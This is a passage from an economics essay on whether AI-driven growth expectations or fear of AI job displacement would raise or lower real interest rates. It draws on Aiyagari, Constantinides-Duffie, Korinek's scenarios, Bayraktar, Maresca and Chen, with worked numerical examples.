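Aiyagari's economy doesn't grow, so saving only replaces worn-out machines. The saving rate is then δ times K/Y, and each saving rate corresponds to one return on capital. In a replication notebook, Huang and Sun (2019) quote a saving rate of 24.14 percent for Aiyagari's case with γ = 1, a standard deviation of earnings of about 20 percent and shocks that fade by a tenth each year.

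| Case | Saving rate | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 23.7% | 4.2% |
| γ = 1, 20% standard deviation, slow-fading shocks | 24.1% | 3.9% |
| Saving 3 points higher (upper end of plausible settings) | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Saving 7 points higher (high variability and persistence) | 30.7% | 1.4% |
| Saving 14 points higher (high variability and persistence) | 37.7% | −0.4% |

Ordinary income risk lowers the interest rate by 0.25 to about 1.4 percentage points, and extreme risk lowers it by 3 to 4.5 points. For the rate to fall by the one to two points that Rachel gives for standard models, the saving rate would have to be 2 to 5 points above its full-insurance level. The top of that range is higher than Aiyagari thought plausible.

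The effect is much smaller than in Huggett's tightest cases because households can own machines. These are worth about three years of output, so many households already have a cushion, and firms can put extra savings to use without a large fall in the rate. Huggett had expected machines to matter for this reason. But wealth in Aiyagari's economy is distributed much more unequally than income, and the households without a cushion are the most exposed to a bad year.

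The large figures are also the least reliable. Kirkby (2022), in *Quantitative Macroeconomics*, recomputed the results of fourteen well-known papers in the field, including those of Huggett and Aiyagari. The main findings held up, but Aiyagari's results for high risk and high risk aversion contained substantial numerical error. The error is hard to trace because the original code is not available online and Aiyagari has died.

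The results also depend heavily on how economists approximate income risk, because a worker's pay in these models can take only a few values. Huang and Sun used three levels of income where Aiyagari had used seven, and got a saving rate of 24.38 percent instead of 24.14. That difference is too small to matter, but Kirkby shows a larger one in a model of the credit squeeze after 2007, where other reasonable approximations of the same income risk can leave interest rates stuck at zero for decades instead of a few years. Models of AI displacement have the same weakness, and there is no past data on the risk they try to represent.

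### Why lasting losses matter more

The setting most relevant to AI is how long income shocks last. Suppose the translator has 30 working years left and interest is zero. If she loses half her pay for one year, she can spread the $30,000 loss over those years by spending $1,000 a year less. If she loses half her pay for good, she has to spend $30,000 a year less. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth about 3 percent more to her after the temporary loss, and four times as much after the permanent one.

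The same savings also protect her far less against the permanent loss. Savings of $30,000 cover the temporary loss completely, but they would replace only one year of the pay she would miss if the loss were permanent. She still has a stronger reason to save against the permanent loss, even though she can't save enough to cover it, because each dollar she has saved is worth more to her when she has so few.

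Aiyagari's model of earnings isolates this effect. Each year, the gap between a worker's pay and the average equals a fraction of last year's gap plus a random shock. Aiyagari tried fractions of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and made the shocks smaller as the fraction rose so that the overall spread of earnings stayed the same. With a fraction of 0.3, a worker whose pay is 20 percent below average expects to be 6 percent below it next year and 2 percent below it the year after. Her expected total loss is about 1.4 times the first year's shortfall. With a fraction of 0.9, she expects to be 18 percent below average next year, and her expected total loss is about ten times the first year's shortfall.

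Even at an annual persistence of 0.9, half of any earnings loss disappears in less than seven years. In Huggett's model, spells without work last about four months. A worker whose occupation disappears may never earn as much again, which would make the loss last longer than any that either of them studied and precautionary saving stronger.

*Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith* (Walsh and Young, 2025) solves Aiyagari's model for 24,000 random combinations of settings, half of which include a small chance that a worker's earnings drop to almost nothing and stay there for a while. In 250 combinations, all of which included this risk, the economy had three possible interest rates instead of one. At the lowest of the three, savers lose money on their wealth every year.

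This happens because households that are frightened enough respond to a lower return by saving more. They want a certain amount of protection, and if interest provides less of it, they need more wealth. The economy could then move from a high rate to a low one just because people expected it to. Walsh and Young never found multiple interest rates when less than about 19 percent of machines wore out each period, or when risk aversion was below about 1.5. Aiyagari's figure for wear is 8 percent, so multiple rates are probably unrealistic. But even without them, the same behaviour would make the rate fall further for a given rise in fear, because a lower rate would do less to discourage saving.

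### Government debt as a cushion

Worried households can also hold government bonds, and, as in Rachel's model, they will hold more of them only if the real rate rises.

Suppose an economy has a single household, and the government borrows $10,000, gives it to the household and plans to raise taxes later to repay the debt. If the household can borrow freely and expects the taxes, it saves the whole $10,000 to pay them. The wealth it wants to hold rises by exactly as much as the debt, so the interest rate doesn't change.

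Some households behave differently when they face uninsured risk and borrowing limits. A household that has reached its borrowing limit spends the money because it wanted to borrow more, so the government has in effect borrowed on its behalf. Another household keeps the money as a cushion and stops cutting its spending to build one. Desired wealth therefore rises by less than government debt, and the interest rate goes up. The bonds would change nothing, however, if banks responded to the future taxes by cutting every household's borrowing limit by $10,000.

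In Rachel's calibration, extra debt worth 50 percent of GDP raised the real rate by about 0.6 points, more than twice the quarter-point fall that ordinary income risk caused in Aiyagari's case with γ = 1. Extreme risk would be much harder to offset. In the case where saving is 7 points higher, the real rate falls by 2.8 points, and cancelling that fall would take extra debt of more than 230 percent of GDP if the effect of debt stayed proportional.

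Governments could also raise the rate more cheaply by providing the missing insurance themselves. A benefit that replaced most of a displaced worker's pay would reduce the need to save against job loss, even if the government paid for it out of current taxes. If it borrowed the money instead, the new bonds would push the rate up further.

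## How much displacement risk would cancel the effect of faster growth?

The real rate falls only if φ, the amount by which fear lowers it, increases by more than faster growth adds. Suppose AI leads investors to expect growth of 5 percent a year instead of 2 percent, but also creates a yearly risk that a household permanently loses half its income. If the household has no way to soften the loss, a 5 percent risk cancels the entire effect of faster growth on the real rate.

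### A loss that nobody can trade away

The example follows *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers* (Constantinides and Duffie, 1996), which models households whose pay suffers lasting shocks they cannot insure against. In such an economy, the Euler equation has to include how much consumption growth varies across households as well as how fast average consumption grows. The shocks have to last, because households could cover temporary losses from savings.

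Households in this economy can trade shares and bonds but choose not to. Constantinides and Ghosh (2014) explain why in *Asset Pricing with Countercyclical Household Consumption Risk*, using a later version of the model. Every household faces the same odds of the same percentage loss, and a rich household dislikes that loss as much as a poor one, so all of them put the same value on a bond. If one wanted to buy at the going price, all would, and nobody would sell. The interest rate settles where nobody wants to trade, and each household spends what it earns.

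This example uses γ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, which means people value next year's well-being 1 percent less than this year's. With 2 percent growth and no risk, a bond that pays $1 next year is worth 0.99/1.02, or 97.1 cents, and yields 3.0 percent. With 5 percent growth, people will be richer next year and need the extra dollar less, so the bond is worth 94.3 cents and yields 6.1 percent.

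Now add a 5 percent chance each year that a household's income drops to half its present level. Average income still grows by 5 percent, so the other 95 percent of households must gain 7.9 percent. An extra dollar is worth twice as much as today to a household that has lost half its income, and 0.93 times as much to one that has gained 7.9 percent. The average is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.98,

compared with 0.95 without the risk. The bond is worth 97.1 cents again, and the rate is back at 3.0 percent. The gains of the 95 percent do little to offset the fear, because an extra dollar loses only 7 percent of its value to a household that gains and doubles in value to one that loses.

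In general, let p be the yearly chance of a loss, k the fraction of today's income that the unlucky household keeps, and β the discount factor. Then

1/(1 + r) = β × [p × k^(−γ) + (1 − p) × G^(−γ)], with G = (1 + g − pk)/(1 − p).

G is the growth factor of the households that escape the loss.

| Growth and risk (γ = 1) | Real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk | 3.0% |
| 5% growth, no risk | 6.1% |
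| 5% growth, 5% chance of losing half | 3.0% |
| 5% growth, 10% chance of losing half | 0.0% |
| 5% growth, 5% chance of losing a fifth | 5.7% |

The effect on the rate grows faster than the loss itself. A 50% loss is two and a half times as large as a 20% loss, but it lowers the rate by about seven times as much.

### The break-even risk

Setting the rate in the formula equal to the rate at the old growth rate, g₀, gives the risk that cancels the effect of faster growth. At γ = 1 the terms in p² drop out, which leaves

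p = k(g − g₀) / [(1 + g)(1 + g₀) − 2k(1 + g₀) + k²].

For a loss of half, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 and the denominator is 0.301, so p is 5.0 percent. At higher values of γ, the equation has to be solved numerically.

| Permanent loss of income | Break-even yearly chance, γ = 1 | Break-even yearly chance, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 30% | 21% |
| A quarter | 22% | 14% |
| Half | 5.0% | 2.5% |
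| Three quarters | 1.2% | 0.4% |

A higher γ strengthens the effects of both growth and fear, but it strengthens the effect of fear more. At γ = 2, growth of 5 percent alone would push the rate to 11.4 percent. But an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a household that has lost half its income as it would be without the loss, and adding the 5 percent displacement risk lowers the rate to −0.6 percent.

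The shape of the risk also matters. Constantinides and Duffie assume that each year's gains and losses follow a bell curve. Replacing the 5 percent chance of losing half with a bell curve of the same spread would give almost the same rate at γ = 1, 3.1 percent. At γ = 2, the rate would be 2.4 percent instead of −0.6 percent, because households with a high γ care most about very large losses, which are rare under a bell curve.

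Actual incomes look more like the lopsided case. Schmidt (2014), in *Climbing and Falling Off the Ladder*, describes losing a job as a rare disaster that strikes one household while the economy as a whole may be doing fine. Schmidt's evidence comes from the Social Security earnings of a tenth of American men aged 25 to 60. In recessions, the typical change in pay hardly moves, but large losses become more common and large gains rarer. Constantinides and Ghosh find a similar pattern in household spending, although their survey data are noisy. Their estimated model of these risks fits the average safe rate, and its rate is lower in recessions, when households face more risk.

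Schmidt points out that, with this approach, a modeller who can choose the risk freely can get almost any interest rate. Constantinides and Duffie showed that, for almost any path of average consumption and asset returns, one can construct a pattern of household shocks that accounts for it. The example is therefore informative only if its risk resembles one that workers actually face.

### Why the example is an upper bound

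The example gives an upper bound on how far a shared risk of a given size can lower the rate, because in it a household's spending falls by the full amount of its lost pay. Most households have some protection against lost pay, and each kind weakens the effect.

A second earner gives a household a good deal of protection against displacement. Suppose two partners earn the same, each faces a 5 percent chance of losing half their pay, and their risks are independent. The chance that both lose pay in the same year is only one in 400, and if one of them does, the couple's income falls by about a fifth. The real interest rate is then 5.0 percent instead of 3.0 percent. The protection would be much weaker if both partners were translators, because they would be more likely to lose pay at the same time.

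Public benefits have a similar effect. If insurance replaced half of the loss, so that a displaced household kept 75 percent of its income, the rate would rise to 5.4 percent, most of the way back to the 6.1 percent it would be without the risk. This holds even though the other households pay for the insurance.

Income from wealth can soften the loss of a job. Wages make up about 60 percent of national income. If every household also received an equal share of the other 40 percent, losing half of its pay would reduce its income by 30 percent, and the rate would be 5.2 percent. But many households own very little, so this protection goes mainly to wealthier households, which need it least.

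The effect would also be smaller if displaced workers found new jobs, since the example assumes their income never recovers. It assumes too that households face the same risk every year. At 5 percent a year, about 40 percent of households would lose half their income at least once within a decade.

### What displaced workers have lost so far

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed American workers through Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost, on average, 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next twenty years if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent, with later losses discounted at 5 percent a year. On the same basis, a permanent 50 percent pay cut would cost more than six years of earnings.

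These were men under 50 who had held their jobs for at least three years, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*. Such workers probably have more to lose than someone who has just started a job.

*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* restates the losses as 11.0 percent of lifetime earnings in expansions and 18.6 percent in recessions. In the example, a 5 percent yearly chance of permanently earning 18.6 percent less lowers the rate from 6.1 to 5.8 percent at γ = 1. A loss of 11.0 percent lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If AI displacement resembles past displacement, it cannot come close to cancelling the effect of 5 percent growth.

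The effect also depends on how unevenly the losses fall on displaced workers. The same 18.6 percent average could come from 37 percent of them permanently losing half their pay while the rest lose nothing. The rate would then fall to 5.1 percent, a drop of one percentage point instead of a quarter of a point. Losses in past layoffs were surely uneven to some extent, so the true effect probably lies between the two.

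Past layoffs may also be a poor guide to AI. A worker whose factory closed could usually look for similar work elsewhere, whereas AI could shrink a whole occupation at once. That could make losses larger, since Davis and von Wachter found that they were twice as large when unemployment was high. Standard labour market models would probably miss this effect. The best of those they tested produced losses of only 2.4 percent in expansions and 2.7 percent in recessions.

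### Displacement in published AI scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, helps show how much displacement might come with a given amount of growth. It describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI does about 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The workers at risk are those in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up about 62 percent of American employment.

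The table below compares the fall in cognitive employment with the break-even risk. It sets g to each scenario's GDP growth and g₀ to 2 percent, the growth rate without AI.

| Scenario | GDP growth in 2030 | Break-even chance of losing half, γ = 1 | Break-even chance of losing half, γ = 2 | Cognitive jobs lost per year, mid-2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
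| Substantial | 5.4% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 16% | 8.5% | 6.1% |

At γ = 1, the effect of faster growth easily exceeds that of displacement risk in all three scenarios, even if every lost job halves a worker's income for good. At γ = 2, the two effects are closer in the extreme scenario. Almost all of the change in these scenarios comes after 2027, so cognitive workers could lose 11 percent of their jobs in each of the last two years, which is more than the break-even 8.5 percent. But for displacement risk to cancel the effect of growth, a lost job would have to reduce a worker's income by far more than it has in the past. Korinek and colleagues estimate that displaced workers who find new work lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the losses mostly among those who change occupation.

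Displaced workers fare even better in the paper's own model, because anyone who moves to another occupation immediately earns the going wage there. In the extreme scenario, that wage is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, since plumbers and nurses' aides have become scarce. The main risk to cognitive workers is a long job search, and 17.9 percent of them are unemployed in 2030.

How the loss is shared depends on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages could fall freely, they would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. This pay cut is close to the loss of half in the example, but it would hit everyone in these occupations, so it would be an expected loss rather than a risk. Workers elsewhere would expect higher pay, which would offset part of the effect on saving.

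GDP growth also overstates g for most people in the extreme scenario. GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but total wages are only 0.5 percent higher. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. A household that lives on wages would expect growth of about 2 percent a year at best. If every household lived on wages, the 5 percent chance of losing half would take the real interest rate to 0.3 percent. Whether bond prices reflect these households' fears or the owners' gains depends on who holds shares and who holds bonds.

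The paper does not show whether the safe rate would rise or fall. The return on capital rises from 6.5 percent to 6.6, 7.0 and 8.3 percent in the three scenarios, because firms want more machines than savers immediately supply. In the extreme scenario, it would reach 10.3 percent if savers responded less, and stay at 6.5 percent if they supplied any amount at the old return. Households in the model don't choose how much to save, so neither hopes of growth nor fear of displacement affects the result. Korinek and colleagues note that linking the return to growth could raise it substantially, and they plan to add this link.

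Ordinary Americans seem to expect an outcome in the middle. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults, and the median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment about 4 percent lower by 2030. The median respondent also thought that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with about three months for a normal job search. That loss is serious, but savings of a few months' pay could mostly cover it.

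### An automation model with saving

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) lets households respond. The model adds automation to an economy like Aiyagari's. Workers move between a low-skilled and a high-skilled group, cannot insure against these moves, and save by owning capital. Firms decide how much to automate. The paper compares an economy without automation to two economies with it.

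In the adverse scenario, automation replaces much of the work of low-skilled people, makes it harder for them to become skilled, and makes existing machines obsolete much faster. In the productivity-led scenario, automation raises output more, replaces less low-skilled work, and has little effect on how quickly existing machines become obsolete. The returns in the table are net of depreciation, and the productivity-led return comes from the model's formula.

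| | No automation | Adverse | Productivity-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.40 | 1.09 | 2.01 |
| Capital | 2.54 | 2.04 | 4.14 |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | 1.12 | 1.59 | 2.12 |
| Return before wear | 19.8% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Wear and obsolescence | 6.0% | 19.1% | 6.9% |
| Return on capital | 13.8% | 0.1% | 10.6% |

The return on capital falls in both scenarios. In the productivity-led one, output is 44 percent higher than without automation, but skilled pay rises from 1.7 times unskilled pay to more than 4 times. Households own 63 percent more capital, which lowers its return. Low-skilled households with little wealth spend 17 percent less than they would without automation, even though total spending is 18 percent higher.

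Most of the fall in the real interest rate to 0.1 percent in the adverse scenario comes from an assumption about how fast capital wears out, not from fear of displacement. Capital earns almost as much before depreciation as it did without automation, but 19 percent of it now wears out or becomes obsolete each period, up from 6 percent. Bayraktar has no direct estimate for the 19 percent figure.

Fear explains why households accept such a low return. A low-skilled worker in this economy earns less than a tenth of what a skilled one does, so people save even when saving earns them nothing. If households had still required 13.8 percent, firms could have used only about 0.9 units of capital, less than half of what households actually hold. With full insurance, households would have required 15 percent, their rate of impatience.

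Changing workers' prospects alone has a clear effect on the return. Bayraktar kept the amount of automation in the adverse scenario fixed and varied only its effect on people's chances of becoming skilled. The return was 0.1 percent when automation made becoming skilled harder, 1.0 percent when it made no difference, and 3.5 percent when it made becoming skilled easier.

These percentages are not forecasts of annual interest rates. Bayraktar chose the 15 percent rate of impatience for computational reasons. With much lower values, households save so much that their wealth reaches the upper limit set in the calculation. In the adverse scenario, a worker stays low-skilled for only about three periods on average and high-skilled for little more than one, whereas a displaced household in Constantinides and Duffie's economy never expects to recover. Capital is also the only asset, so the model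 has no separate safe rate.

Bayraktar also estimated that the current American economy is close to the border between the two scenarios, slightly on the adverse side. That estimate depends on assumed values for how much AI raises wages in general and how much it lowers the pay of exposed workers. A modest change in either value would put the economy on the other side of the border.

The most important limit is that Bayraktar compares steady states, in which automation has already finished and the economy has settled. People in an automated economy still fear losing their skilled status, but they don't fear a change that is yet to come. They don't expect to get richer either. Output is higher in the productivity-led economy than in the one without automation, but it is constant within each, so g in the Ramsey rule is zero in both. With no expected growth to push the return up, uninsured risk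 can only hold it below 15 percent, and the model can't show how the two forces compare while an economy is changing.

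## Does it matter who can own the machines?

Ownership can decide which way the safe rate moves. If people who fear for their wages can borrow to buy a stake in the machines, their fear pushes the rate up. If they can buy only safe bonds, it pushes the rate down. Caleb Maresca has written a paper on each case. Households in both papers expect AI to take over human work, but the one-year rate rises to between 10 and 16 percent in the first, while the safe rate falls to almost zero in the second.

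### A race to own capital

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes an economy of identical households that work, own capital and can lend to one another. Transformative AI may arrive in any year. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year and AI takes over every job. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the pay for it now goes to whoever controls the AI workers. A household's share of them depends on how much capital it owns on the day AI arrives:

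share of AI labour = (household's capital / average capital)^λ, scaled so that the shares add up to one.

The number λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its capital. If λ is 0, every household gets an AI worker that exactly replaces its own labour, and the model becomes Chow and colleagues' growth scenario without extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour. If λ is very high, the richest get nearly all the AI labour. Maresca leaves open whether the rich would win control through markets or through politics.

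The arrival dates come from two forecasts, one by Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years. The table shows interest rates in the first year after households start to take these forecasts seriously.

| λ | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
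| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Almost all of the increase comes from moving λ from 0 to 1. Growth expectations alone barely change the one-year rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. The race to build up capital changes it immediately, because a household that waits until next year may be too late.

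### Why more saving goes with a higher rate

Households in this economy start by saving about 80 percent of output. In Aiyagari's model, extra saving lowered the interest rate because frightened households wanted wealth of any kind. Maresca's households want capital in particular, since a bond brings no AI labour. Each would like to borrow money and buy capital with it. But they are all identical, so nobody wants to lend, and the rate rises until borrowing no longer pays. At that point,

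bond rate ≈ rental return on capital + p × λ × V/k,

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year, k is the household's capital and V is what the future income from its AI workers is worth to it today.

The paper's settings make V very large. Without any prospect of AI, a household that produces $100,000 a year owns about $675,000 of capital and spends about $71,000 a year. Suppose it buys 1 percent more capital, for $6,750, and AI then arrives. With λ at 1, it gets 1 percent more AI labour, which lets it spend about 1 percent more in every later year. Impatience is only 1 percent a year, so a permanent gain is worth almost a hundred times as much as the same gain for one year, and the extra AI labour is worth about $69,000 to the household today. Even a 1 percent chance of it is worth $690, a return of about 10 percent on the $6,750.

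As households cut their spending to save more, each dollar they still spend becomes more valuable to them. Once their spending falls to $20,000 a year, a 1 percent chance of AI adds only about 3 percentage points to the return on capital. A 2 to 3 percent chance would add 6 to 9 points, which fits the increase of nearly 7 points under Cotra's forecast.

The Euler equation leads to the same answer from the spending side. Households have cut their spending sharply this year and expect it to recover. At γ = 1, a one-year rate of 9.9 percent means they expect to spend roughly 9 percent more next year.

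The rental return, which is what a firm pays to use a machine after allowing for wear, moves the other way. It starts at about 2.8 percent, falls to about 2.6 percent after a year of saving 80 percent of output, and keeps falling as capital accumulates. Households accept the low return because owning the machine also improves their chances in the race. But in equilibrium everybody saves equally, so when AI arrives each household gets the same share it would have had without the race. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma.

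The high bond rate depends on two assumptions: everybody can own capital and borrow to buy it, and only capital counts when AI labour is handed out. If wealth gave people control through politics, a bond might count as much as a machine. Both assets would then carry the same bonus, so the bond rate would fall to the rental return, which is below 3 percent, even though households would still be racing.

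### Objections to the race

Maresca and a co-author posted a summary, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader objected to the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that saving heavily isn't self-defeating because savings pay for data centres, which bring transformative AI sooner. Maresca agreed that the model leaves out this link, but he thought the race was also real. He quoted Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who expected companies to overbuild because "everybody's going to race".

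The reader's objection is mainly about welfare, but the same gap in the model also matters for the interest rate. Maresca's model has a fixed number of AI workers. If companies could keep building them, their pay would fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity that run them, and a household that missed the race could buy its AI labour later. V would be much smaller, and so would the increase in the rate. However, building all those machines would take a lot of money, which could push rates up for a different reason. Maresca considered letting households accumulate AI labour but left that for later work.

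The 80 percent saving rate is also far above what real households save, as Maresca acknowledges. It depends on an impatience of 1 percent and on households that plan for the distant future and care only about consumption. At an impatience of 4 percent, a permanent gain would be worth about 25 years of that gain instead of 100, which would cut V by about three quarters.

The 10 percent bond rate also depends on the assumption that everybody believes the forecasts. Most people don't follow AI closely and probably expect the economy to go on much as before. People who believed in the race could borrow from them, and the rate would have to rise much less.

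### Workers with only bonds to buy

In Maresca's second paper, people who live on their wages still fear losing their jobs to AI but cannot buy risky assets. They save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to a passage quoted in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their savings can go only into safe assets, which pushes the safe rate down. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted, the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year.

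People who own the machines do very well in this economy. The equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent, and because the safe rate is near zero, the expected return on shares is also more than 20 percent a year. In the race, by contrast, capital paid less than bonds. Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism by looking at who sets bond prices. Good news about AI can shift wealth towards people who hold risky assets and lower the expected consumption of people who buy safe bonds. The bond buyers may even expect their consumption to fall while the whole economy booms, which would make the g in the Ramsey rule negative.

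In this model, bond yields at every maturity fall only slightly, even if AI spreads very quickly. This can be consistent with a safe rate near zero, because a large fall that is uncertain and some way off would lower today's ten-year yield only a little.

Maresca sees no contradiction between the papers and writes that they "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That is fair if the real economy lies between them, but a range from about zero to 16 percent isn't very informative without knowing which paper's assumptions are more realistic.

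### The assumption that changes the sign

A small example shows how much ownership matters. Output is 100 this year, of which workers earn 60 in wages and owners receive 40 from their shares. Next year there is an even chance that both incomes grow by 2 percent or that AI raises output by 20 percent, halves wages to 30 and raises the owners' income to 90. Expected output growth is 11 percent, as in Maresca's second paper. Everyone has γ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and only these two years matter.

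| What workers can do | Safe rate | Expected return on shares |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of AI | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Buy shares, and borrow to do so | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| Buy only bonds | −3.1% | 15.6% |
| Buy shares, but not borrow | −8.9% | 6.1% |

Expected growth and the threat to wages are the same in the last three rows. When workers can buy shares and borrow, the safe rate is the same as it would be if a single household owned everything, but the safe rate falls below zero when workers can hold only bonds.

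In that case the workers save 8.5 of their 60, and the owners borrow it. The owners borrow no more than this, even at a negative rate and with shares that return 15.6 percent, because borrowing is dangerous for them. If AI doesn't arrive, they will receive 40.8 and owe 8.3, which leaves 32.5 to live on, compared with 48.5 this year. The large equity premium compensates them for bearing the risk alone.

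Workers who can buy shares borrow instead of lending, which raises the interest rate, as in Maresca's race. A worker earning $60,000 would borrow $38,000 and hold $47,000 of shares, which would pay off if AI halved her wages. But few banks would lend that much to someone whose job is at risk.

In the last row, the rate falls even though workers own some shares. Workers who can't borrow put about $11,000 each into shares, and nobody supplies safe bonds. The owners, who have sold some of their shares, now want protection in case AI doesn't arrive. Government debt would provide some of it, so the rate in a real economy would not fall this far. Still, whether the rate rises or falls depends on borrowing as well as on access to the stock market.

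The safe rate also depends on how much AI cuts wages. If workers can hold only bonds and AI leaves their wages at 60, the rate is about 10 percent. If wages fall by a third, it is about 3 percent, the same as with no chance of AI. Larger wage cuts push the rate below that.

Keeping workers out of the stock market lowers the safe rate only because nobody knows whether the boom will come. Suppose everybody knew that output would grow by 11 percent and that wages would fall from 60 to 45.6, the average of the two outcomes. The safe rate would then be 12.1 percent whoever owned the shares, because the winners' wish to borrow would offset the losers' wish to save, as with the translator's expected loss.

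Donaldson, Kim and Mehra describe a similar squeeze without AI in *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*. As inequality grows in their model, shareholders' consumption becomes more volatile, so they want more bonds as a precaution. Workers also want more bonds because their wages become less stable. Real returns fall as both groups compete for the same supply of safe assets. The model reproduces the main patterns in American asset prices, which makes this kind of effect more plausible, but slowly rising inequality is a much milder shock than the automation of most jobs.

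### Who owns shares

Neither of Maresca's economies looks like the United States. Households own equal stakes in the first paper, and workers can't own shares in the second. Somewhat more than half of American families own shares, mostly through retirement accounts, but the richest tenth own most of the shares by value.

The amount of stock people own matters more than the number of people who own it. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and has $50,000 of shares in a retirement account. If AI halved her pay and doubled the value of her shares, she would gain $50,000 once and lose $30,000 a year. Her lost pay would exceed the gain in less than two years. Surveys would count her as a shareholder, but her fears and her reasons for saving are close to those of a worker with no shares. On this evidence, the second paper's workers better represent most households.

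That does not settle whether interest rates rise or fall, because a minority of households hold most of the wealth. In the example, workers earn 60 percent of income and save a seventh of their pay, so their saving has a large effect on the bond market. A real worker may fear for her job but save almost nothing because she has rent to pay. Wealthy families hold large amounts of both shares and bonds, and their choices to save or spend could outweigh those of millions of smaller savers, as Chow and colleagues argued.

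A worker who never buys a share can still own some through a pension fund, and a bank can lend her deposit to a firm that builds machines. The more risk these institutions can carry, the less her saving has to push down the safe rate. *Institutional Asset Pricing with Segmentation and Household Heterogeneity* (Gopalakrishna, Gu and Payne, 2026) models households that face limits on which markets they can enter, alongside banks that offer deposits and funds that offer pensions. In the model, tighter restrictions on the financial sector make it more stable but lead to slower growth, more inequality or both.

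### Buying AI shares as insurance

People who can buy shares may still be unable to invest in the leading AI companies. According to the summary of Maresca's first paper, hardly anybody can do so unless they work there, belong to a venture fund or find somebody willing to sell privately. Maresca takes this as a reason to think that λ is above 1, which would push rates up. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, starts from the same fact but builds a model in which the safe rate falls.

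Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his specification. His preface lists remaining errors, including one in a proposition about when households would try to block AI. The share valuations don't depend on that proposition, and recomputing them from the household's Euler equation gives the same figures.

The household in Chen's model can buy any listed share, but not founders' stakes, private companies or companies that don't exist yet. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. In the main case, it raises the economy's consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of that consumption, so the household consumes 25 percent less than before. At Chen's γ of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to the household.

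Listed AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the singularity and 32 percent afterwards. Their dividends more than triple when the household becomes poorer, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. AI shares therefore work as partial insurance, and the household pays extra for them. If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, the ratios are 10.4 and 9.8.

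Chen doesn't price a bond, but the same Euler equation gives its rate. The table compares it with the expected returns on shares.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Safe bond | Other shares | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 1% | 10.4% | 9.9% | 7.3% |

The model's safe rates are far too high, as is common in simple models, so the changes are more informative than the levels. A 1 percent chance of a singularity lowers the safe rate by 2.4 percentage points, even though it raises the expected growth of the whole economy. If the household kept its full share of consumption, the same chance would raise the rate by about 0.9 points. The rate would not change if a singularity reduced the household's share by a third, because the household's consumption would then stay the same.

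A bond is weaker insurance against the singularity than an AI share, because it pays the same amount whether or not the singularity happens. Frightened investors who can buy both would bid up AI shares first and bonds by less, so bond yields would fall by less than the expected return on AI shares.

The equity premium therefore has the opposite sign from the one in Maresca's second paper. In that paper, a small group of owners holds all the shares, and its fortunes rise and fall with them, so it demands a return more than 20 percentage points above the safe rate. Chen's household holds shares as insurance against a loss elsewhere, so it accepts a lower return on them than on a safe bond. The safe rate falls in both models, so an investor can't tell from a falling rate alone which model is closer to the truth.

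Current share prices look more like those in Chen's model. If dividends grew at 11 percent along with the economy and shares had to return more than 20 percent, dividends would have to be more than 9 percent of share prices. In May 2026, S&P 500 dividends were about 1 percent of share prices. This is weak evidence against Maresca's second paper, because today's prices mostly reflect the years before any such economy arrives, and high share prices have many other possible causes. Chen compares his model's valuations with the rise of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index relative to the S&P 500. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since part of that rise came from faster growth in profits.

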